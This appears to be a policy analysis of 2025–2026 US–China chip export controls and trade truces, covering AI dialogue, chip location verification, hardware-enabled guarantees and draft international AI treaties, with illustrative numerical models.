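Bessent announced on September 23, 2026 that the truce would be extended from November 10 to January 10, 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The New York Times reported that the United States would keep certain tariffs and restrictions suspended and China would keep supplying rare earths, according to Prokerala's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026).

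Companies then waited six weeks for the legal text. BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on November 5, four days before the first suspension was due to end. In the document, BIS gave no reason for the extension, did not mention China or the truce, and said it had not yet considered the public comments on the original rule.

On November 9, Beijing announced two-month extensions of two of its own suspensions. One suspends a ban on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The other suspends a ban on certain American entities trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Both bans date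 from April 2025, so Beijing did not impose them in response to the Affiliates Rule.

The two governments also mean different things by a suspension. Beijing has in effect replaced a ban with case-by-case review, so Chinese companies must still apply for permission to deal with these American entities. The American suspension lifts the Affiliates Rule's licence requirement entirely.

| Date | United States | China |
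|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Sharply raises tariffs | Requires licences for several rare earths and restricts listed US entities |
| Late May 2025 | Restricts EDA software | |
| Early July 2025 | Lifts the EDA restrictions | |
| September 29, 2025 | Affiliates Rule takes effect | |
| October 9, 2025 | | Announces wider rare-earth controls |
| November 10, 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |
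| November 9 and 10, 2026 | Extends the suspension to January 10, 2027 | Extends its suspensions on listed US entities by two months |

Bessent judged China's compliance partly by its farm purchases. He said Beijing was on course to buy the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but was falling short on other American farm goods. Washington still extended the truce. This should reassure Beijing that a small shortfall will not bring back the Affiliates Rule, but it also makes the threat to reinstate the rule slightly less believable.

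The shorter extension weakens that reassurance. A subsidiary of a listed company knows when its access to American goods may end, so it has reason to buy what it needs before January 10. A factory manager choosing between an American and a Chinese supplier for the next five years would give little weight to a two-month permission.

### What the governments agreed about AI in September

AI came onto the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on it (CGTN, 2026). The newsletter aisafetychina noted that the dialogue was likely to end a two-year freeze in official talks. The previous talks, in May 2024, had led later that year to an agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control. But four months after the visit, the two sides had signed nothing on AI, according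 to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes and summarises. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

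| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) | "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

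The disagreement over the name matters little in practice, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But the White House announced a shared term that does not appear in Beijing's account, which is a reason to be cautious about later American reports of what China has agreed to.

A bigger problem is that "incident" is undefined. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Even a loosely defined channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers and officials needed to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

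Neither government set limits on chips, training runs or models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports.

The Chinese ministry listed the AI dialogue and the trade truce among the same eight outcomes but did not connect them. In Washington, Bessent handles both. He negotiated the truce and the incident channel, and his department helped write the remote-access rule, so an exchange of chips for AI commitments would be easy to organise if Trump wanted one.

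### The Shenzhen understandings

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

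The scope of the agreement is unclear even in Bessent's account. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, then of AI not being autonomous in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a large operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

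Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

China's official account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. He had made the same point about human control in Washington, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military decisions, minimum guardrails, chips or the session of the new AI dialogue due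 that month.

Beijing may still have agreed to what Bessent described. Official summaries leave out a lot, and human control over military decisions would fit Xi's general principle. But without a text from both governments, they would begin any later dispute over an automated weapon by arguing about what the presidents had said.

The United States held its position on chips in Shenzhen. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, and he credited Trump with a "very firm line". He attributed the low sales to a "paucity of orders" from China as it builds its own chips. His explanation omits Beijing's import limits, which kept out chips that Chinese companies wanted.

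### The remote-access rule as a test

The rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry had accused Washington of departing from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, Global Times reported. China could have responded by refusing to cooperate on AI, but Xi met Trump and called for closer cooperation on AI safety. This is evidence that new chip controls do not necessarily make such cooperation impossible.

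So a new control did not stop the two leaders from discussing AI risks or Washington from announcing an understanding. That counts against the claim that any tightening ends such talks, at least when Beijing wants the wider relationship to go well. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) suggested after the May summit that Beijing was trying to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Walking out over one rule could have brought more of both.

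The test provides much weaker evidence about an agreement that would require China to give something up. None of the Shenzhen understandings limits or counts chips, and a government can endorse human control without changing any training run. Suppose an observer thought it 50 percent likely that new controls harm AI talks. Vague understandings are easy to announce, so they might follow 80 percent of the time if controls do harm and 90 percent if they don't. Seeing one should raise the observer's belief that controls are harmless only to about 53 percent. An agreement between the two countries to inspect each other's data centres might follow 10 percent of the time if controls do harm and 40 percent if they don't, so seeing one should have raised that belief to 80 percent.

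The timing weakens the test further. Trump and Xi had planned in September to attend each other's summits, and Xi was hosting more than a dozen other leaders, so cancelling three days after BIS released the rule would have been diplomatically damaging. Beijing may also have declined to endorse something stronger because of the rule, but an outside observer could not tell whether it had.

The Affiliates Rule of autumn 2025, like the remote-access rule, came shortly before a leaders' meeting. China announced its rare-earth controls within ten days of the Affiliates Rule, but at first it answered the remote-access rule only with protests and threats. This may be because the remote-access rule affects far fewer Chinese companies, or because by November 2026 Beijing had a truce to protect. China could also still retaliate. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said on November 17 that China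 would take "necessary steps" to protect its interests, but it did not name any or give a date.

Beijing's complaint also raises a separate problem, which is that the assurances were vague. If the presidents had agreed that neither side would add export controls during the truce, Washington broke its word. But the September list published by the Chinese ministry contains no such promise and only refers back to the outcomes of trade talks in Kuala Lumpur. With terms this vague, the two governments can disagree in good faith about whether Washington kept the truce.

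### What trading the controls does to their value

The trades of 2025 can be read as hopeful for AI safety. A control that can never be lifted gives a country no reason to change its behaviour, and Washington has now shown that it will lift or suspend restrictions when it gets something in return. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States consider offering China looser controls in exchange for a pact on AI safety, Domino Theory reports. The Affiliates Rule gives his idea some support, because Washington kept it suspended for the promised year and then renewed the suspension.

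But so far the US has traded away controls only for things other than AI safety. Washington lifted the EDA restrictions and suspended the Affiliates Rule in deals about rare earths and trade, and Bessent checked China's compliance by how many tonnes of soybeans it had bought. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China can get a control lifted by restricting minerals or buying more crops.

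That conclusion would make a safety deal harder to get. Suppose, with invented values, that Beijing would gain 10 from the lifting of a control, and would give up 3 by supplying rare earths or 8 by admitting inspectors to its data centres. Beijing would benefit from either deal, but it will offer the rare earths because it gives up less. Washington can get the inspectors only if it refuses to lift the control for anything else, and that refusal would hurt American manufacturers if China cut off their magnets.

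China's dominance in rare earths also makes it harder for the United States to enforce a safety agreement by threatening to cut off chips. If China broke the agreement and Washington stopped chip sales, Beijing could respond with rare earth export controls, as it did in October 2025. The threat is believable only if the United States can bear the shortage that might follow, so new mines and refineries outside China may do as much to help enforce an AI agreement as another chip rule would.

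*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two countries leave export controls out of their AI talks and conduct a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks. The 2026 talks have looked much like this. Leaving chips out protects the talks from trade disputes, but it also means that neither side loses chips if it ignores what the experts agree on.

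The controls may harm even separate talks. Triolo, responding to Anthropic's case for stricter limits, wrote that a strategy presenting Chinese progress as illicit "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Shenzhen is some evidence against a strong form of this claim, since the leaders kept talking. But Triolo was writing about cooperation between technical experts, which may be more fragile than a summit.

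On balance, Washington has shown that it will trade technology controls, but it has given Beijing little reason to think that safer AI development would earn better access. Beijing had no such reason before the trades either, because AI safety was not among the stated aims of the 2022 controls. The trades have also given Beijing an easier way to win concessions than through safer AI development.

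The next opportunity to change this is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Reuters expects the meeting to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. BigGo Finance reported that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but the suspension of the Affiliates Rule still ends on January 10. Foreign data centres with large Chinese customers also face a licensing deadline on February 17. Washington would repeat the pattern of 2025 if it relaxed that deadline in return for rare earths or farm purchases, but it would be trading chip access for AI safety for the first time if it asked instead for Chinese reports on large training runs.

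## Checking where chips are: an anti-smuggling tool that treaties would also need

Chinese reports on large training runs would be of little use unless someone could check them, and that requires knowing where the chips are. The US government already wants to know where American chips are because of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, about half the number BIS had approved for legal sale there by May 2026. Tracking chips' locations could help both to detect smuggling and to verify a treaty, but China may not accept it in a treaty after the United States has used it to enforce an embargo.

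### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server also times the exchange.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and back, so

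maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because signing the number and passing through network equipment also take time. But a radio link could carry the signal at up to 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would use 1,500 km as the limit.

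If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. Servers in several cities narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

A slow reply proves much less. A 30-millisecond round trip means the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, which is far enough to be in Shenzhen, but it could also be in Singapore on a congested network. A chip that does not reply may be in China, broken or switched off. Quick replies can clear most chips, while slow or missing ones give investigators a reason to look.

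The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is roughly the distance between Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

Strictly speaking, the method locates the secret key rather than the chip itself. If a smuggler extracted the key and put it in a device near the server, the device could respond in place of a chip in China. The method also can't show who is using a chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check while a Chinese company trained a model on it over the internet, so location checks alone cannot enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

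The alternatives have worse problems. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals can be faked and often can't get through data centre walls. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, told Tavenner that only delay measurements and physical inspections currently met the group's standards. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements did.

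Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and predicts that location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

### The Chip Security Act

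A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). As originally written, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker version in March 2026. According to the provisions quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a delay-based check or a periodic audit of the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out that the text does not require surprise audits, so a smuggler might be able to prepare for an audit.

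Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

The industry opposed even this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

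Supporters are trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Lawmakers were still weighing the chip bill on November 30, and Rehman expected the final text of the defence act in December.

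### Nvidia's own tool

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). That December, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool, to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

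EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a system that locates chips using server data and communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026. The system relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so it leaves out the H100s and H200s already in use. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to companies that refuse.

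The location data will help operators answer BIS audits, but Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get the data outside audits. CSET recommends that an independent organisation run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, and Nvidia has one because it would be checking on its own customers.

### The backdoor dispute

Shortly before lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. He also wanted to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

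When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, it said American experts had revealed that the company's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). This closely resembles what Foster had said, but the regulator described tracking and shutdown as existing features, while Foster had described what the hardware could support and what he wanted the law to require.

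Nvidia denied this and said it wanted "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, similarly quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers with AI chips (Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). Most were in the packaging, but some were inside the servers. These trackers were separate devices, so they are not evidence of a backdoor in the H20. But they showed that the US government was willing to track hardware secretly, which made Nvidia's denial less reassuring.

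The dispute probably damaged trust among Chinese officials more than among Chinese companies. Although Nvidia said the regulator's questions had discouraged H20 buyers, Chinese companies were still eager for H200s a year later. They may have thought the chips were safe, or accepted some risk because they needed the computing power. Either way, a treaty would need the Chinese government's consent, and its regulator has publicly treated location tracking as a security threat.

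Some Chinese coverage has been more measured. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says Fleet Intelligence should not be seen as a built-in GPS locator or a remote off-switch.

### Chips that enforce agreed rules

A treaty might require checks on more than a chip's location. Petrie and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would let a chip enforce rules that several governments had agreed.

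The design adds a second, "guarantee" processor to the AI chip and seals it in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors the instructions and data going in and out, and counts the operations the chip performs. It can produce a signed record of how much computing a training run used or which data went into it. It could also show that a chip had not performed a forbidden operation.

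The processor could also enforce limits by requiring the chip to have an operating licence that expires unless all or a majority of the participating governments renew it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys or blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source components for the guarantee processor, so that each government's engineers could examine how it works.

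In another design by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each control a piece of essential circuitry. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Using many blocks makes tampering harder because an attacker would have to defeat many of them, but spreading them across the chip also leaves each one physically exposed.

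Neither design is close to use. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a chip would slow down if a guarantee processor checked all its traffic. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism already has working systems or functional prototypes. Engineers could build a "near-term" mechanism without new fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build a "speculative" one. Where published assessments disagreed, he used the more cautious one.

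| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Registry of individual chips | Near-term |
| Location checks by delay | Near-term in software, requires R&D for strongly tamper-resistant hardware |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
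| FlexHEG records | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Joint government approval of each training run | Speculative |

He concludes that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are the least ready. That is true of automatic checks on what chips are computing, but inspectors could already visit large data centres and count the chips. Inspections are an expensive way to find a few smuggled servers, but they are better value at a declared site with 100,000 chips.

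In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a facility could be before a treaty's checks stop working. They compared eight sets of proposals and found a chip location registry in seven. The eighth, by Ramiah and colleagues, tracks chip production.

Hidden chips are the main weakness. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI figures in which researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million attributed to China. A US law on future exports would do little to find chips already abroad, so a treaty would have to begin with declarations and a search for undeclared chips.

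### From an embargo to a neutral check

The central difficulty is political. A delay measurement works the same way whether it is used to catch smugglers or verify a treaty, but the two uses differ greatly in who controls the measurement and what happens to the results. Under the Chip Security Act, American officials would decide where a chip may go and investigate if it seemed to have gone elsewhere. A treaty would require both governments to see the results and agree on what counts as a violation.

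Changing export rules make this worse. A Chinese company that let Washington locate its chips under current rules would also be giving it information that could help enforce later ones. A buyer that had seen BIS restrict rentals in November 2026 would have good reason to worry about data it had shared while its business was still legal. This objection would be weaker if the controls were stable, because the buyer would know how the data could be used.

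The fear that tracking will lead to remote control is also reasonable. The Chip Security Act would not require kill switches, but Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which chips would need an operating licence before they could connect. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank paper on the method, suggests that regulators might one day lock down or slow chips in restricted locations. Beijing's regulator exaggerated what the H20 does, but others had already suggested controlling chips remotely.

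Even if Washington had never restricted a chip, China would have reason to distrust any security hardware designed by an American company, and that distrust might have blocked a neutral check. But if Beijing raised the alleged backdoors partly as a bargaining move, it could drop its objection if offered a good enough deal. The embargo therefore probably makes a neutral check harder to negotiate, but not impossible.

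The best answer to this difficulty is a separate system that neither government controls. Engineers from both countries could examine an open design and agree on exactly what it reports. Ansari mentions privacy-protecting versions of location checking, which might let a chip confirm that it is in a declared area without revealing its exact position. Both governments could also help run the landmark servers, so neither would have to rely on the other's timing data.

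Even with an open design, a government would need to know that the finished chip matched the published plans, so inspectors from both sides would have to pick chips at random and take some apart. Nvidia burns secret keys into its H100s during manufacture. If an American company alone handled those keys, Beijing could suspect that the company had kept copies and could fake a chip's replies. Both governments would therefore also need to supervise how the keys are made and installed.

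The system would also have to cover Huawei's chips, and American officials would be just as suspicious of keys that Huawei had installed. Both countries therefore have a reason to prefer a shared design, and Nvidia's tool could not simply become the treaty's registry.

The records that BIS might keep have the same problem. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and Rehman wants to make this record-keeping compulsory because it could help verify a treaty. The records would help Washington check what China declared about its American chips. But Beijing would learn nothing from them about chips inside the United States, where much of the world's most advanced AI training takes place.

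## Draft treaties that rely on control of AI chips

China has no reason to take part in a chip register that reports only to the US government. Several researchers have drafted agreements that would bind both countries, or at least offer chips in return for safety commitments. All of these drafts depend on advanced chips being scarce and traceable, but they use US export controls in different ways, so another policy reversal would harm some much more than others.

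### Four designs

The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen treaty articles that would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Belfield's less drastic Secure Chips Agreement would let frontier AI development continue under safety rules and keep advanced chips from countries that don't apply them.

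*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button", a set of controls on hardware, sales and production that could stop large training runs anywhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines what governments could agree on if every new data-centre chip had FlexHEG, the sealed processor that checks what an AI chip is doing.

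| | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Pause button | Hardware guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Chip-producing US allies, then importers that accept safety rules | All countries, ideally | Ideally every country that can make AI chips |
| What it limits | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Large imports of the best chips | Training above a threshold that experts revise | Whatever members write into the chips |
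| How members count chips | Register of all clusters above 16 H100s | Unique IDs and a record of transfers | Global registry and checks on buyers | Registry, random inspections and a census of older chips |
| Response to violations | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force | No more advanced chips until the country complies | Chips block the run; regulators seize hardware or impose fines | Chips refuse forbidden work, or other members retaliate |

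MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its 2024 model V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and would update the list every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the training limit. The November 2026 rule on remote access starts at about 47 times the computing power of 16 H100s.

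Part of the MIRI draft may already be out of date. The draft restricts training much more than the use of finished models, and Scher and colleagues warn that more invasive controls would be necessary once AI could do much of the work of developing AI. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, he gave AI's growing role in that work as one reason.

The pause-button paper mentions higher limits from other proposals, such as 10^25 operations for a training run or 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s, making it far easier to find than the smallest clusters on MIRI's register. But a fixed limit permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve. To offset the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, their limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below one chip in about two and a half years, which is why they also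 want to restrict research.

Belfield's plan needs fewer governments at the start. The main chip-producing countries and territories are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and six companies could supply the first reports for a registry. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety standards and check whether countries met them. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, so in his plan the controls would put pressure on China before they became part of any bargain with it.

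Under the MIRI draft, an executive council made up of the United States and China would have to approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The council would apparently also need consensus to find that a member had broken the rules. Either country could still act alone against the other, because the draft allows any member with credible evidence to take "protective actions", up to military attacks on AI hardware. Enforcement between the two strongest members would therefore depend on what each could do to the other, and stopping chip sales is one of the milder options.

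Aarne and Petrie would move some of the enforcement into the chips. In one version, the chips only produce proof of their activity, and governments retaliate against a member that breaks the rules or stops supplying proof. In the other, the chips enforce a common set of rules, and changes take effect only if all or most members sign them. A country could leave only gradually, by making new chips without a sealed processor, so the others would have time to react.

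### What the drafts take from export controls

Export controls could, in these agreements, make a cut-off believable, allow a government to promise supply, produce a register of chips, and help keep production concentrated in a few places.

| Function | Where it matters most | What a reversal does |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of cut-off | Secure Chips Agreement | Selling chips without asking for safer AI weakens it at once |
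| Promise of supply | Secure Chips Agreement and MIRI draft | Banning a chip that met the rules weakens it at once |
| Register of chips | All four | Cancelling a rule ends the count made under it, but company records remain |
| Concentrated production | All four | Little changes at first; buyers' investment in other suppliers erodes it later |

Most proposals rely more on monitoring chips than on withholding them. Of the eight sets of proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three include export controls on AI chips, while six track chip production and seven use on-site inspectors. Belfield's plan, which was not among the eight, is unusual in making access to chips the main reward and loss of access the main penalty.

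His plan is therefore the most vulnerable to looser controls, such as the H200 approval. He argued that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips entirely, whereas his agreement would let China regain access if its safety practices could be verified. Since January 2026, Chinese companies have been able to apply for H200s without any national commitment on AI safety. Washington has thus given away part of the reward, though the agreement could still offer Nvidia's newer chips.

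The MIRI draft promises supply more definitely. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, the reverse of current policy on sales of the best chips to China. Sales of chipmaking tools would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a member might use the tools to build up its chip industry and then leave the treaty. Washington could therefore veto tool sales to China for as long as the treaty lasted. The promise of chips would reduce Beijing's need for its own chip industry, but the veto on tools would strengthen its reasons for wanting one.

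A chip register is easier to protect from reversals. When Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it lost the count of chip orders the rule would have produced. But manufacturers, distributors and data centres keep their own sales records, which Scher and colleagues would use to check what countries declare. The technical definitions have also survived every reversal. The MIRI draft uses the same formula for total processing performance (TPP) as the US rules, and Aarne and Petrie cite the 2023 US definition of an AI chip as a useful starting point.

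Loosening export controls can even make chips easier to count, because a licensed H200 leaves a record of its buyer, while a smuggled chip usually leaves none. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty tracked every new chip, members would have to search for hidden ones only when they joined. That search becomes harder as more untracked chips reach the market beforehand, whether through smuggling or under rules that required no records.

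Of the conditions these treaties rely on, concentrated chip production lasts longest when export controls are reversed, because cancelling a licensing policy does not relocate TSMC's factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that export controls can make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to cooperate. It also suggests that a treaty might be unnecessary in the short term if strong chip controls and very good security for model weights preserved the American lead. That alternative depends on steady controls even more than a treaty does.

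Production may be less concentrated than the proposals assume. Koopmanschap and Barten list only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but China's CXMT was expanding its own HBM production in 2026. China's output is still far too small to replace Nvidia's. However, a treaty that could have halted production in 2025 through monitoring of three memory companies would now require monitoring of at least four, including CXMT, which is subject to the Chinese government's authority.

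Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their hardware limits, tracking and regulation to the legs of a tripod, and say the system would probably collapse without any one of them. Export controls are part of the regulation leg. By that reasoning, a reversal would be very serious, but production limits could serve some of the same purpose if China and the United States both accepted them. The MIRI draft allows such limits so that no member can stockpile chips before leaving.

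### When compliance pays

A simple calculation illustrates how the threat of a cut-off and the promise of supply work together. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate what Beijing wants. S is the value of chip supply to a country, and R is what the country gives up by restraining its AI development. The chance that supply continues if the country complies is a, and the chance that supply stops if it does not comply is t.

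A country that complies expects a × S − R. A country that doesn't comply expects (1 − t) × S. Compliance pays when the first is larger, which simplifies to

(a + t − 1) × S > R

The left side is the leverage that chips provide. The table assumes that R is 30.

| Situation | a | t | S | Leverage | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat and assurance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
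| Doubtful threat and assurance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | No |
| Supply decided by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Embargo that nobody expects to end | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Reliable sales whatever the country does | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Credible promises after substitution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 35 | 28 | No |

Steady policy is not enough to create leverage. An unconditional embargo and reliable, unconditional sales are both predictable, but neither gives a country a reason to change how it develops AI, because complying would not change its supply of chips.

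If the country puts a at 0.3 or lower, no threat to cut off chips can make compliance worthwhile in this example, even if a cut-off is certain to follow a violation. A promise to keep supplying chips is harder to keep when it also depends on private companies. If Washington and Nvidia are each 80 percent likely to keep supplying, and they decide independently, a is 0.64. Compliance is then worthwhile only if t is above 0.66.

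Substitution lowers S, and so does a stockpile for as long as it lasts. S also depends on who is judging it. Chinese companies were eager for H200s in 2026, but the Chinese government kept most of the licensed chips out of the mainland. A treaty would need the government's consent, and the government seems to value American supply less than the companies do.

### Why assurances are hard to give

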